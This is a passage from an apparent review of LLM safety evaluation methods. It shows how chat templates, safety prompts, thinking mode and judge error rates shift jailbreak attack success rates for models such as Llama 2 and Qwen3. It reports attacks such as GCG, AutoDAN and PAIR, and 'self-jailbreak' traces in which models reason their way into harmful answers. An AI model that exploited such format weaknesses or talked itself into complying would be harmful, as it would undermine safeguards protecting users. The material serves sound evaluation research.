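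When the base models had to continue an answer that started with the opening words of a refusal, the most effective opening cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. When the supplied opening was harmful text instead, the safety-trained assistants went from almost never producing harmful content to producing it more than half the time.

This argument is about answers, but it suggests why the template matters. The first token of an answer comes directly after the template's last marker, and the model learned in safety training to start refusals there. If the same request is put in another format, the answer starts in a position that the training may not have covered. If its first words then differ, the model is unlikely to return to a refusal later in the answer. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for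 the measurements below, and Lyu and colleagues say that the mechanism behind their results is not well understood.

Qi and colleagues proposed two remedies: training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and a fine-tuning objective that limits changes to the first tokens. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, later used the second to repair models that harmful fine-tuning data had damaged. In one test, a damaged Llama 2 answered 61.9% of harmful requests. The rate was 5.9% when the model was repaired and tested in its native chat format, and 50.1% when both were done in a minimal format. Because the repair and test formats changed together, these rates can't show which one mattered. Qi and colleagues also designed the objective to prevent damage, not to undo it. Still, this model's safety depended on the format even after repair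 with a method meant to deepen safety.

### The same weights in different formats

Guo and colleagues also tested the original models, before any damage or repair, on 700 harmful requests. No weights changed between the two columns.

| Model | Minimal format | Native chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 18.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.6% | 9.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 6.7% | 2.4% |

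All three models answered harmful requests more often in the minimal format than in their native format. In a third format, one model's rate was far above its native rate, while the other two stayed close to theirs.

Whether a template effect shows up depends on the requests tested. Lyu and colleagues tested the original Llama-2-7B-chat on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests from categories on which fine-tuned models tend to fail. The ASR was 11.75% in a minimal format without role markers, 2.75% with the markers, and zero with the markers and Llama 2's safety prompt. On AdvBench, no format produced more than one success in 520 requests, so testing on AdvBench alone would not have revealed the effect.

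These were plain requests. Xu and colleagues measured the effect under two attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR, on 50 AdvBench requests. In one experiment, they kept each model's own template and added a strong safety prompt. In the other, they left the system prompt empty and replaced each model's template with a generic one. Each cell gives the ASR in percent before and after the change.

| Model | AutoDAN, safety prompt added | AutoDAN, generic template | PAIR, safety prompt added | PAIR, generic template |
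|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28 → 0 | 28 → 46 | 16 → 0 | 16 → 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14 → 0 | 14 → 68 | 8 → 0 | 8 → 26 |
| Vicuna-7B | 90 → 64 | 90 → 80 | 68 → 32 | 68 → 80 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 88 → 60 | 84 → 82 | 42 → 26 | 44 → 58 |
| Mistral-7B | 90 → 82 | 86 → 74 | 88 → 60 | 86 → 80 |

The safety prompt lowered the rate in all ten cases, by 8 to 36 points and by about 21 on average. The generic template raised it in five cases and lowered it in the other five. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model's own template makes it more robust. Their numbers bear this out for Llama 3, where AutoDAN broke 27 more requests under the generic template, but not for Mistral, where both attacks did slightly worse. The falls amount to six requests at most and could be noise. (The starting rates for Qwen and Mistral differ by up to 4 points between the two experiments, although the condition appears to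 be the same.)

The template can also change which model looks safer. AutoDAN succeeded half as often against Llama 3 as against Llama 2 when each model used its own template, but its success rate was 22 percentage points higher against Llama 3 when both used the generic template.

Neither format is correct for every purpose, so the threat model should specify the format. If a company serves a model through its own interface, the company chooses the template, and the relevant rate is the one measured in that format. Anyone who downloads open weights can choose any format, so the rate in the native format may understate the risk.

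### Fine-tuning in one format and testing in another

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of harmless grade-school maths problems. They trained separate models on each of five formats, with three random seeds, and tested each model in all five. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4 for the three formats that use Llama 2's role markers. One adds a standard instruction wording from Alpaca, an earlier fine-tuned model, and another adds Llama 2's safety prompt.

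| Format in fine-tuning | Tested with markers only | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Markers only | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Alpaca wording | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

In each column, the model fine-tuned in that column's format has the highest rate. The two formats without role markers also gave high rates, 40.08% and 57.50%, when the team used the same format for fine-tuning and testing.

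Suppose a team wants to know whether to include the safety prompt during fine-tuning. Including it looks better if they test with markers only (6.83% against 11.00%), but leaving it out looks far better if they test with the safety prompt (1.08% against 18.08%). Both comparisons use the same backbone, dataset, judge and requests, and each keeps the test format fixed. The results still conflict because the effect of the fine-tuning format depends on the test format.

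Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at test time. This slightly reduces the gain from fine-tuning, with accuracy on the maths problems at 30.0%, against 33.5% with the safety prompt in both stages. Adding the prompt at test time also helped against GCG, an attack that appends a string found by search. The attack succeeded on 36.67% of requests to the model fine-tuned with markers only, and on 15.00% when the safety prompt was added.

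The format's effect depends on the fine-tuning data. After a single run on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, the model fine-tuned with only markers had an ASR of 36.25% when tested in that same format and 2.50% when tested with the safety prompt. After fine-tuning on medical dialogues, every ASR on DirectHarm4 stayed below 4%.

### A safety loss that survived a change of format

Results like these mean that any reported loss of safety could be an artefact of the test format. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) checked this for their own finding in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. Knowledge distillation trains a small student model to match the output probabilities of a larger teacher. The researchers distilled three students on harmless instructions, once with the chat template and once with plain text, and tested all of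 them with the chat template. The students trained with the template were less safe than the original models and the students trained on plain text. The researchers then repeated the tests in plain text on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Student and benchmark | Chat test: original | Chat test: distilled with template | Chat test: distilled on plain text | Plain test: original | Plain test: distilled with template | Plain test: distilled on plain text |
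|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 35.4 | 42.6 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 | 35.2 | 54.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 27.6 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 71.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 33.9 | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.0 | 34.9 | 44.9 | 54.1 | 57.7 |

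Distillation with the chat template raised the ASR above the original's in all twelve comparisons, but the size of the increase varied a good deal. For Llama on HarmBench, it was 27.6 points in the chat test and 7.1 in the plain test, mostly because the original model was much less safe in plain text. For Gemma on SORRY-Bench, it was 35.3 points in the chat test and 51.6 in the plain test. Comparing the original Llama in the chat format with its distilled version in plain text would have shown an increase of 30.4 points on HarmBench, but 23.3 of those points would have come from the change in format alone.

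The second finding, that distilling on plain text is safer, was less consistent. It held in all six chat tests but in only four of the six plain ones, and one of those four, Qwen on HarmBench, was nearly a tie. The result was reversed for Gemma on HarmBench and Qwen on SORRY-Bench. The advice to distil on plain text therefore applies to models that people will use through the chat template, which is how Budathoki and colleagues frame it.

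They also removed parts of the template on HarmBench to see whether a particular marker caused the loss. The table shows the difference in percentage points between the two ASRs, calculated as the ASR of the student distilled with the template minus the ASR of the original.

| Change to the test format | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sequence and turn boundary markers | +9.4 | +7.7 | +6.0 |
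| No role markers | +2.4 | +8.2 | −3.0 |
| Request alone | +4.1 | +2.5 | +0.6 |

Eight of the nine differences have the same sign, although the smallest of these is too small to be strong evidence. The exception is Qwen without role markers, where the original model's rate had already risen to 48.8%. No single marker explains the loss in all three families.

The models' activations give further evidence that the weights changed in a way that matters for safety. For each model, the researchers estimated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts and compared it with the original model's. The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means no change, was between 0.53 and 0.75 after distillation with the template and at least 0.97 after distillation on plain text.

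The cause within distillation is less clear. Budathoki and colleagues tested two of the students with different formats for student and teacher, and they name the student's template as the main driver. But Llama's ASR on HarmBench was 39.8% when both student and teacher used the chat template and 29.8% when neither did. It was only 13.4% when just the student used it and 11.4% when just the teacher did. On that benchmark, whether the two formats match seems to matter more than which format the student uses.

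### How a format difference passes for a method effect

Xu and colleagues tabulated the settings of earlier attack papers. The GCG paper ran Llama 2 and Vicuna with a safety system prompt, and the AutoDAN paper ran the same two models without one. Their own measurements show how much this can distort a comparison. On Llama 2, AutoDAN succeeded on 28% of requests and PAIR on 16% without the safety prompt, and both fell to zero with it. If one paper had tested AutoDAN without the prompt and another PAIR with it, AutoDAN would have seemed to lead by 28 points:

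$$28 - 0 = (28 - 16) + (16 - 0) = 12 + 16$$

Only the first 12 points come from the attack. If the prompts had been swapped, PAIR would have seemed to lead by 16 points. The developer's figures for Llama 2 have the same problem because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, its technical report used the safety prompt in all its safety evaluations. Those figures are not a valid baseline for an attack on the model without the prompt.

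Errors in shared code can have a similar effect. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for research on model robustness, documents bugs in the chat templates, token filtering and batched generation of existing tools. Correcting them raised ASR by up to 28%, but that figure covers all the corrections together, so the template's share is unknown. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that only 39% of the code repositories for 31 safety benchmarks ran without modification. It warns that the changes each team makes to get the code running may also lead to inconsistent setups.

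A software update can change the prompt format without anyone editing the experiment. The chat template usually comes as a file alongside the weights, and a library fills it in. The file or the library can change while the weights stay the same. If a team reuses last year's baseline results and runs its new method after such an update, the results differ in both method and prompt format. A saved copy of the full prompt, including its markers, would reveal the change in format.

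Researchers often can't check which template or system prompt a hosted model uses. They send a list of messages, and the provider's server applies the template and may add its own instructions. Lyu and colleagues had to adapt their formats to the messages that the GPT-3.5 Turbo interface accepted. On the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding the safety prompt lowered the ASR on DirectHarm4 from 27.25% to 0.75%. If a provider added a similar prompt without announcing it, every later attack could look weak. Researchers could still compare two attacks run side by side, because both would use the same hidden format, but they couldn't safely compare either one with last year's results.

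Some defences consist of a system prompt or include one. Self-Reminder adds a couple of sentences to the system prompt reminding the model to answer responsibly. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, it lowered the average ASR of seven attacks on Llama 2 from 20.6% to 3.4%, while adversarial training left the average at 19.1% and safety training at 22.3%. On Vicuna-13B, Self-Reminder lowered the average from 46.9% to 32.9%, and safety training lowered it to 33.7%. A short prompt can thus lower ASR as much as retraining, or more. If a new defence retrains the model and also adds a safety prompt, its improvement over the bare model includes the prompt's effect and can't be credited to the training alone.

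An ASR and its baseline have to be measured in the same format. Guo and colleagues compared their repair method, ROPD, with rollback, which restores part of the original weights. In one test on Llama 2, ROPD left a lower ASR than rollback in both formats, with 20.1% against 37.7% in the minimal format and 2.1% against 8.4% in the native one. Comparing ROPD's minimal-format result with rollback's native-format result would wrongly favor rollback. The undamaged model's ASR was 18.6% in the minimal format and 1.7% in the native one, so ROPD almost restored the original level of safety, while rollback left the native-format rate at about five times the original.

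## Thinking mode switched on and off

Researchers switch a model's thinking mode on and off to learn whether writing a reasoning trace makes the model safer or easier to jailbreak. The comparison isolates the effect of the trace only if nothing else changes with the mode, but in some models even the weights change.

### How developers implement the setting

Qwen3, the open model family in most of the studies below, offers both modes in one set of weights. Its chat template has markers for the beginning and end of a reasoning trace. When a researcher turns thinking off, the template inserts an empty trace at the start of the assistant's turn, and the model goes straight to the answer. The prompts for the two modes differ by only a few tokens.

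OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have low, medium and high effort levels instead of an on/off switch. The system prompt sets the level, and the model writes a shorter or longer reasoning trace. Changing the level also keeps the weights fixed, but comparing low and high effort measures the effect of more reasoning, not the effect of turning reasoning on.

Hosted models are harder to classify because a user can't see whether both modes use the same weights. In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2026) compared the two modes under four jailbreak attacks. For hosted versions of Qwen and Doubao, Yang switched thinking on and off with a parameter in the request. DeepSeek's service instead required a choice between two model names, one for DeepSeek-V3 and the other for DeepSeek-R1, so the mode and the weights changed together.

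Some developers train and release separate models for the two modes. Ai2, for instance, offers OLMo 3 in Instruct and Think versions. Qwen's developers also released separate instruct and thinking models when they updated parts of the Qwen3 family in mid-2025, so a Qwen3 model may not have a thinking switch.

| Implementation | Example | Are the weights fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in the chat template | Original Qwen3 models | Yes |
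| Effort level in the system prompt | GPT-OSS | Yes, but no setting without reasoning |
| Parameter in a hosted service | Hosted Qwen and Doubao | Users can't check |
| Two model names in one service | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | No |
| Two released models | OLMo 3 Instruct and Think | No |

### Sampling settings and missing answers

Even when the weights are fixed, sampling settings can differ between thinking modes. Qwen3's model card recommends a temperature of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without. It also warns against greedy decoding in thinking mode, because a model that always picks the most likely next token can repeat itself endlessly. Researchers can isolate the effect of the switch by using the same sampling settings in both modes, but this may put one mode at a disadvantage. If they use the recommended settings for each mode instead, the comparison is closer to ordinary use, but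 the temperature changes along with the mode. These approaches estimate different quantities, so a study should state which one it measures.

The token limit matters more with thinking on because the reasoning trace uses part of it. A model that reaches the limit in the middle of its trace never gives a final answer, and how researchers count these missing answers can substantially change the measured unsafe rate. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested VibeThinker-3B, a small model that always reasons, on 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. The model finished an answer to only 765 of them, and the judge called 140 of those answers unsafe. The unsafe rate was therefore 18.3% of finished answers, or 11.7% of all requests. If every missing answer had been unsafe, the rate would have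 been 47.9% of all requests.

None of these denominators is wrong, but counting a blank as safe makes a model look safer when it has only run out of tokens. Latif and colleagues therefore divide by the finished answers and report what share of answers finished alongside the rate. This also has a weakness, because the requests it leaves out, which lead to very long traces, may differ from the rest.

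A blank response from a hosted model may have several causes. In the same study, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 115 of the 1,200 requests, and the provider blocked another 96. The researchers counted all of these as safe. They had left the token limit at the testing software's default of 1,024. Hidden reasoning counts towards the limit in OpenAI's models, so the model may have reached it on some requests before writing an answer. Counting the blank and blocked responses as safe had little effect on the unsafe rate, which was 2.5% over all requests and 3.0% over the responses that the judge evaluated.

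### Which text the judge reads

A response with thinking on has two parts, and the judge may read either or both. A model might work out harmful instructions in its trace and then refuse in its answer. Latif and colleagues define three scoring rules for such cases:

- Answer scoring applies the judge to the final answer alone.
- Trace-or-answer scoring applies the judge to each part separately and counts the response as unsafe if either part is.
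- Full-output scoring gives the judge the whole response at once.

For a request $P$, the trace-or-answer score is

$$J_{\text{any}} = \max\{J(\text{trace}, P),\ J(\text{answer}, P)\}$$

where a missing answer contributes zero. This score can never be lower than the answer score of the same response. With thinking off there is no trace, and the two scores are identical. So when researchers use trace-or-answer scoring to compare the modes, they compare one text with two, and the rate can rise with thinking even if the final answers stay exactly the same. The rise is real in the sense that the model did write the harmful text, but it doesn't show that the answers became less safe.

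Scoring the full output doesn't always give a higher unsafe rate than scoring only the answer. In a later experiment on VibeThinker-3B, with eight responses to each of 200 requests, the unsafe rate was 16.6% for answers and 15.4% for full outputs. In 41 cases the judge labelled the answer unsafe but the full response containing it safe. A long trace may make the judge overlook harmful content in the answer. Truncation may also matter, because Latif and colleagues cut judged text to its first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters, so the judge could miss harmful content in the middle of a long trace.

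Rules based on refusal phrases can also misclassify responses when applied to the thinking trace. A trace may include a remark that the request is illegal even though the model then complies, and the rule can count that remark as a refusal. This error can't occur with thinking off. Yang checked several scoring methods against human labels for 1,440 responses and found that phrase matching had the lowest precision, 60%, partly because such words appear in traces.

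Whether to judge the reasoning trace as well as the answer depends on the threat model. Anyone who runs an open model can read its trace, so harmful instructions there are as useful to an attacker as instructions in the answer. If a hosted service hides the trace, only the answer matters to the user.

### Qwen3 with the same weights in both modes

Latif and colleagues ran four Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, keeping each model's token budget and numerical precision the same in both modes. They used 1,636 requests from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench and generated one response per request with greedy decoding. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the reasoning traces and answers separately.

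| Size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Paired rise, answer scoring (95% interval) | Paired rise, trace-or-answer scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 6.2 points (3.9 to 8.4) | 10.0 points |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 9.2 points (7.1 to 11.4) | 13.4 points |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 3.2 points (1.5 to 4.9) | 6.5 points |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 1.7 points (0.1 to 3.4) | 5.2 points |

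The paired rise for answers includes only requests that the model answered in both modes, so it differs slightly from the gap between the two rates. With thinking on, at least 98% of responses had a final answer, so too few lacked one to reverse the direction of the change at any model size.

At 8B, out of 1,626 requests, 28 more went from a safe answer to an unsafe one with thinking on than went from unsafe to safe. The evidence that answers became less safe is borderline, because an exact paired test gives p=0.0535, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, while the interval in the table just excludes zero. Trace-or-answer scoring gives a rise three times as large, with a p-value below one in ten million. A paper that reported only that figure could describe a strong effect of thinking on the safety of Qwen3-8B, although the answers had hardly changed.

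The judge also affects the size of the rise. On the AILuminate requests, the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled 3.6% of the 8B model's responses unsafe with thinking off and 9.1% with it on. On SORRY-Bench, the benchmark's own judge labelled 37.1% as fulfilling the request with thinking off and 58.6% with it on. These rises, of 5.5 and 21.5 points, are much larger than those in Haiku's figures. Some of the difference may come from the requests, which differed between the two judges. The trace may be another cause. In a related test with reworded requests, Latif and colleagues gave SORRY-Bench's judge the raw response for 11 of the 20 styles, and a reasoning model's raw response would include the trace.

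The table doesn't give a clean trend by model size either. Latif and colleagues ran the two smaller models at 16-bit precision and the two larger ones with weights compressed to 4 bits. Compression can't explain a gap between thinking and non-thinking modes within one model, but it could contribute to the difference between the 1.7B model's gap and the 4B model's.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, sent 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, to three larger models, Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, and had Llama Guard 3 classify the results. Harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% at 8B, from 32.3% to 35.6% at 14B and from 30.9% to 41.5% at 32B. The rise was largest in the largest model, whereas in the study by Latif and colleagues it was smallest there. Mao and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the two runs are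 treated as independent samples, the interval for the rise at 14B is about 0.4 to 6.2 points, so this rise, the smallest of the three, could be close to zero. They call the measured quantity the rate of harmful answers, which suggests that the judge didn't read the trace, but their description of the test doesn't confirm this.

### The effect of thinking under different attacks

Yang tested four Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 8B, each with the same weights in thinking and non-thinking mode. The attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, ICA (which puts example exchanges into the prompt) and Virtual Context (which exploits the special tokens of chat formats). The requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, and a response counted as a success only if all three judge models classified it as harmful. The table gives the ASR in percent on AdvBench for two of the four sizes.

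| Attack | 1.7B, off | 1.7B, on | 8B, off | 8B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5.6 | 33.3 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| ICA | 75.6 | 55.2 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| AutoDAN | 91.9 | 98.1 | 22.9 | 40.2 |
| Virtual Context | 10.8 | 13.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Across all four sizes and both benchmarks, the ASR was higher with thinking on in 29 of 32 comparisons. The judges' instructions include a worked example with a reasoning trace, so the judges probably read the traces, and the extra text may account for part of the rise. The AutoDAN results for the two benchmarks also agree to within 0.1 points at every size, which is very unlikely for two different lists of requests, so one set may be a copying error.

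Even so, the mode clearly doesn't affect every attack equally. On the 1.7B model, thinking raised GCG's rate by 27.7 points and lowered ICA's by 20.4. It also changed the order of two attacks. With thinking off, Virtual Context was ahead of GCG by 5.2 points, and with thinking on, GCG was ahead by 20.2. Suppose one paper had published GCG's rate with thinking on and another Virtual Context's rate with thinking off. GCG would seem to lead by 22.5 points, which can be split in two ways:

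$$33.3 - 10.8 = (33.3 - 13.1) + (13.1 - 10.8) = 20.2 + 2.3$$

$$33.3 - 10.8 = (5.6 - 10.8) + (33.3 - 5.6) = -5.2 + 27.7$$

In each line, the first bracket is the effect of choosing GCG and the second is the effect of the thinking mode. Comparing the attacks with thinking on attributes nearly the whole lead to GCG. With thinking off, GCG is the weaker attack, so the mode accounts for more than the whole lead.

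Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles. Under the most effective style for each model, the models fulfilled between 92.6% and 95.3% of requests with thinking off and between 97.9% and 99.1% with it on. Thinking mode can make little difference when the rates are this close to 100%.

Yang's results for hosted Qwen and Doubao were less uniform. The ASR was usually higher with thinking on, but AutoDAN's rate on AdvBench fell from 38.3% to 29.2% for hosted Qwen, and Virtual Context's rate on HarmBench fell from 14.3% to 7.1% for Doubao. To save computation, Yang sent these models prompts that had already worked on open models. The rates therefore measure how well successful prompts transfer, and they aren't comparable with those for the open models.

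### A study in which thinking helped

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, also used the switch in Qwen3, on models from 0.6B to 235B, and found a more complicated pattern. Thinking made the smallest model riskier, mid-sized models safer, and the 235B model riskier again. They suggest that reasoning helps a capable enough model detect harmful intent, but that a very large model tends to comply anyway and gives more usable instructions.

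The reversal at the top of the range comes from one model, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its weights for each token. That design alone doesn't seem to cause the problem, because the 30B Qwen3 model also has it and, with thinking on, had the best overall safety score of the 19 models in the study.

The disagreement at the middle sizes is more puzzling, because Latif et al. and Mao et al. used models from the same family and held the weights fixed. Their set-ups differ from that of Gao et al. in several ways.

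| Study | Requests | Judge | Text judged | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | 1,636 plain harmful requests | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Answer and trace, separately | Unsafe or safe |
| Mao and colleagues | 2,000 jailbreak prompts | Llama Guard 3 | Probably the answer | Harmful or not |
| Yang | AdvBench and HarmBench under four attacks | Three models, unanimous | Probably trace and answer | Harmful or safe |
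| Gao and colleagues | 1,128 harmful queries, balanced by severity | GPT-4o | Answer | Risk and feasibility, each from 0 to 3 |

Reading the trace can't be the whole explanation, because Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers with thinking on even when the judge saw only the answers. The use of jailbreak prompts can't be the whole explanation either, since Latif and colleagues sent plain requests, and the queries in SafeRBench also came from public collections of harmful requests.

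The choice of measure may better explain why the studies disagree. Three of them count unsafe responses, while Gao and colleagues grade how dangerous and how workable each answer is. Suppose a model without thinking gives ten answers of grade 3 to 100 requests and refuses the rest. Its average grade is 0.30, and 10% of its answers are unsafe. With thinking, it gives three answers of grade 3 and twelve of grade 1. The average falls to 0.21, but the share of unsafe answers rises to 15%. Both results would be accurate, but thinking would look safer by average grade and riskier by share of unsafe answers.

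Gao and colleagues also report more refusals with thinking on in mid-sized models, which seems to count against this explanation. But they detect refusals by stock phrases, so a model that apologizes and then partly answers would count as refusing. The phrase rule and the risk grade often diverge in their data. For example, with thinking on, Qwen3-8B gave no explicit refusal in 70.2% of its responses, but its risk score was only 10.2 out of 100, so most of those responses were apparently fairly harmless.

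Sampling may also contribute. Latif and colleagues used greedy decoding, which Qwen's developers advise against in thinking mode, while Gao and colleagues ran open models with recommended settings. If greedy decoding makes reasoning traces worse, it could have increased the number of unsafe answers with thinking on. The high share of finished answers makes endless repetition an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out poorer reasoning.

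These explanations remain untested. The easiest test would be to score one set of responses with both measures. If the sign of the effect differed between the two, the scoring would explain the disagreement. If it didn't, researchers would have to swap the requests and the sampling settings between the studies, one at a time.

### Does the reasoning cause the unsafe answers?

Mao and colleagues read the traces and found that in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had recognized the harm and answered anyway, a pattern they call self-jailbreak. In 59% of these cases for Qwen3-32B, the model added a warning and treated that as enough. In another 37%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, for example as a student's question. Yang found that harmful responses came with longer traces, and that about a third of them mentioned an educational purpose.

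These descriptions fit the idea that a model can argue itself into complying. But they come from unsafe responses with thinking on, and showing that thinking caused those responses requires knowing what the same model would have done with thinking off. In the test by Latif and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gave 299 unsafe answers without thinking and 325 with it, so the trace isn't needed to explain most of the unsafe answers in thinking mode. The model may often write a justification for complying when it would have complied anyway.

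The long traces could also be a result of the decision to comply rather than its cause, since a detailed answer takes more planning than a refusal. Yang adds that about 80% of harmful responses contained a refusal string, and takes this as a sign that the models knew the requests were harmful. But the list of strings includes "never", "is not" and "I must", which can appear in almost any long text.

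Even with fixed weights, turning thinking mode on does more than add reasoning. Developers can train a model on different examples for each mode, so it may have learned to refuse more readily in one of them. Thinking mode also puts a reasoning trace before the answer. If safety training mainly affects the first tokens of a response, as Qi and colleagues argue, the trace might make refusal less likely regardless of its content. A comparison with a neutral trace of the same length could separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of its position, but none of these studies includes one.

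There is better evidence that the content of the trace matters. Yang added text that steered Qwen3's trace towards checking whether the request was safe. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced AutoDAN's ASR on AdvBench from 40.2% to zero. The ASR was 21.5% when the prompt only asked for a safe answer. The added text also told the model to refuse unsafe requests, so reasoning about safety may not explain the whole drop. But the result does show that, with thinking on, the same weights can have very different ASRs depending on what the model writes in its trace.

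All of the fixed-weight results from open models come from the Qwen3 family. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers Pangu, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models and reports that the reasoning-enhanced ones were more vulnerable under every defence configuration. This agrees with the direction of most of the Qwen3 results, but attributing the difference to thinking mode requires knowing whether the weights were the same within each pair.

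### Instruct and thinking models with different weights

Yang's study shows the risk of mixing the two kinds of comparison. It presents its results for nine models as evidence about thinking mode, but the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models can't turn thinking off, so Yang paired each with an ordinary instruct model of the same size. For the 1.5B pair, GCG's ASR on AdvBench was 3.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 86.2% for the distilled model. That 83-point gap is three times the largest gap between the two modes of any Qwen3 model in the study. The distilled model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the instruct model went through its developer's own alignment training, so the comparison mainly shows a difference between two differently trained models.

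OLMo 3 is a closer match because its Instruct and Think versions start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Both versions go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and Latif and colleagues tested a checkpoint from each stage. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Stage | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
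| SFT | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| DPO | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

The final Think model gave more unsafe answers than the final Instruct model on both benchmarks. The paired difference was 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 points on AILuminate (interval 3.7 to 7.5). Both models were still much safer than the base model, whose unsafe-answer rates were 39.0% and 35.4%.

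The branches differ in their training examples and objectives as well as in whether the model writes a trace, so reasoning may not be the cause of this gap. The gap was already present after SFT, and it was smaller after reinforcement learning than after DPO. If the Think branch's SFT data contained fewer or weaker refusals, that alone could have produced the gap.

Five other OLMo 3 models, the RL-Zero models, show how much the training data can matter. They also start from the shared base, but each received reinforcement learning on a different kind of task. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the model trained on following instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. Given this 45-point spread, the choice of training examples could easily account for a gap of 3.7 points.

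Latif and colleagues also set different token limits, allowing the Think models 12,000 tokens and the Instruct models 1,024. All the models gave final answers, but some Instruct answers may have been cut off at the limit, and the judge could assess only the text before the cutoff. If harmful details would have come later, the lower limit made the Instruct models look safer.

To separate training from reasoning, someone would have to run the final Think model without a trace. If its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench were $x$, the gap would split like this:

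$$7.6 - 3.9 = (7.6 - x) + (x - 3.9)$$

The first bracket would be the effect of writing a trace with the Think model's weights, and the second would be the effect of the different training. The two published rates don't determine $x$. The missing run would also need careful interpretation, because a model trained always to reason first might behave oddly when the template gives it an empty trace. Its rate could then reflect the unfamiliar format as much as the absence of reasoning. Qwen3 avoids this problem because its developers trained it to answer with or without reasoning.

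## Judges and attempt counts that vary with the model

Attack success rates for two models may not be comparable even when the requests, judge and number of attempts are the same. The judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's, and extra attempts may help an attacker more against one model than the other.

### How judge errors enter the success rate

Suppose each request gets one response, and an attack truly succeeds on a share $a$ of them. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it labels as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. Adding the correct and the mistaken positive verdicts gives the expected ASR:

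$$E[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR} \times a + \mathrm{FPR} \times (1 - a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a fixed judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different. In their example, the true success rate is 50% on both models and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected ASR is nevertheless 46% for one and 60% for the other. Only one pair of error rates fits each model:

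| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge produces more false negatives than false positives on model A, so the measured ASR is too low, while the reverse happens on model B and the ASR is too high. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show whether the ASR is too high or too low.

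If the judge had the same error rates on both models, the expected gap between them would be

$$(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})(a_A - a_B)$$

If a judge is better than chance and has the same error rates on both models, it would shrink the true gap but could not reverse it. Unequal error rates can reverse it. For example, if the true rate on model A rose to 60%, its expected ASR would be 52%, still below model B's 60%, even though A would now be easier to break.

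False positives matter most on models that are hard to break, because nearly all attacks on them fail and the judge can mislabel those failures as successes. If 1% of attacks truly succeed and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%, the expected ASR is about 3.9%, and roughly three quarters of the counted successes are false.

### Why the errors differ between models

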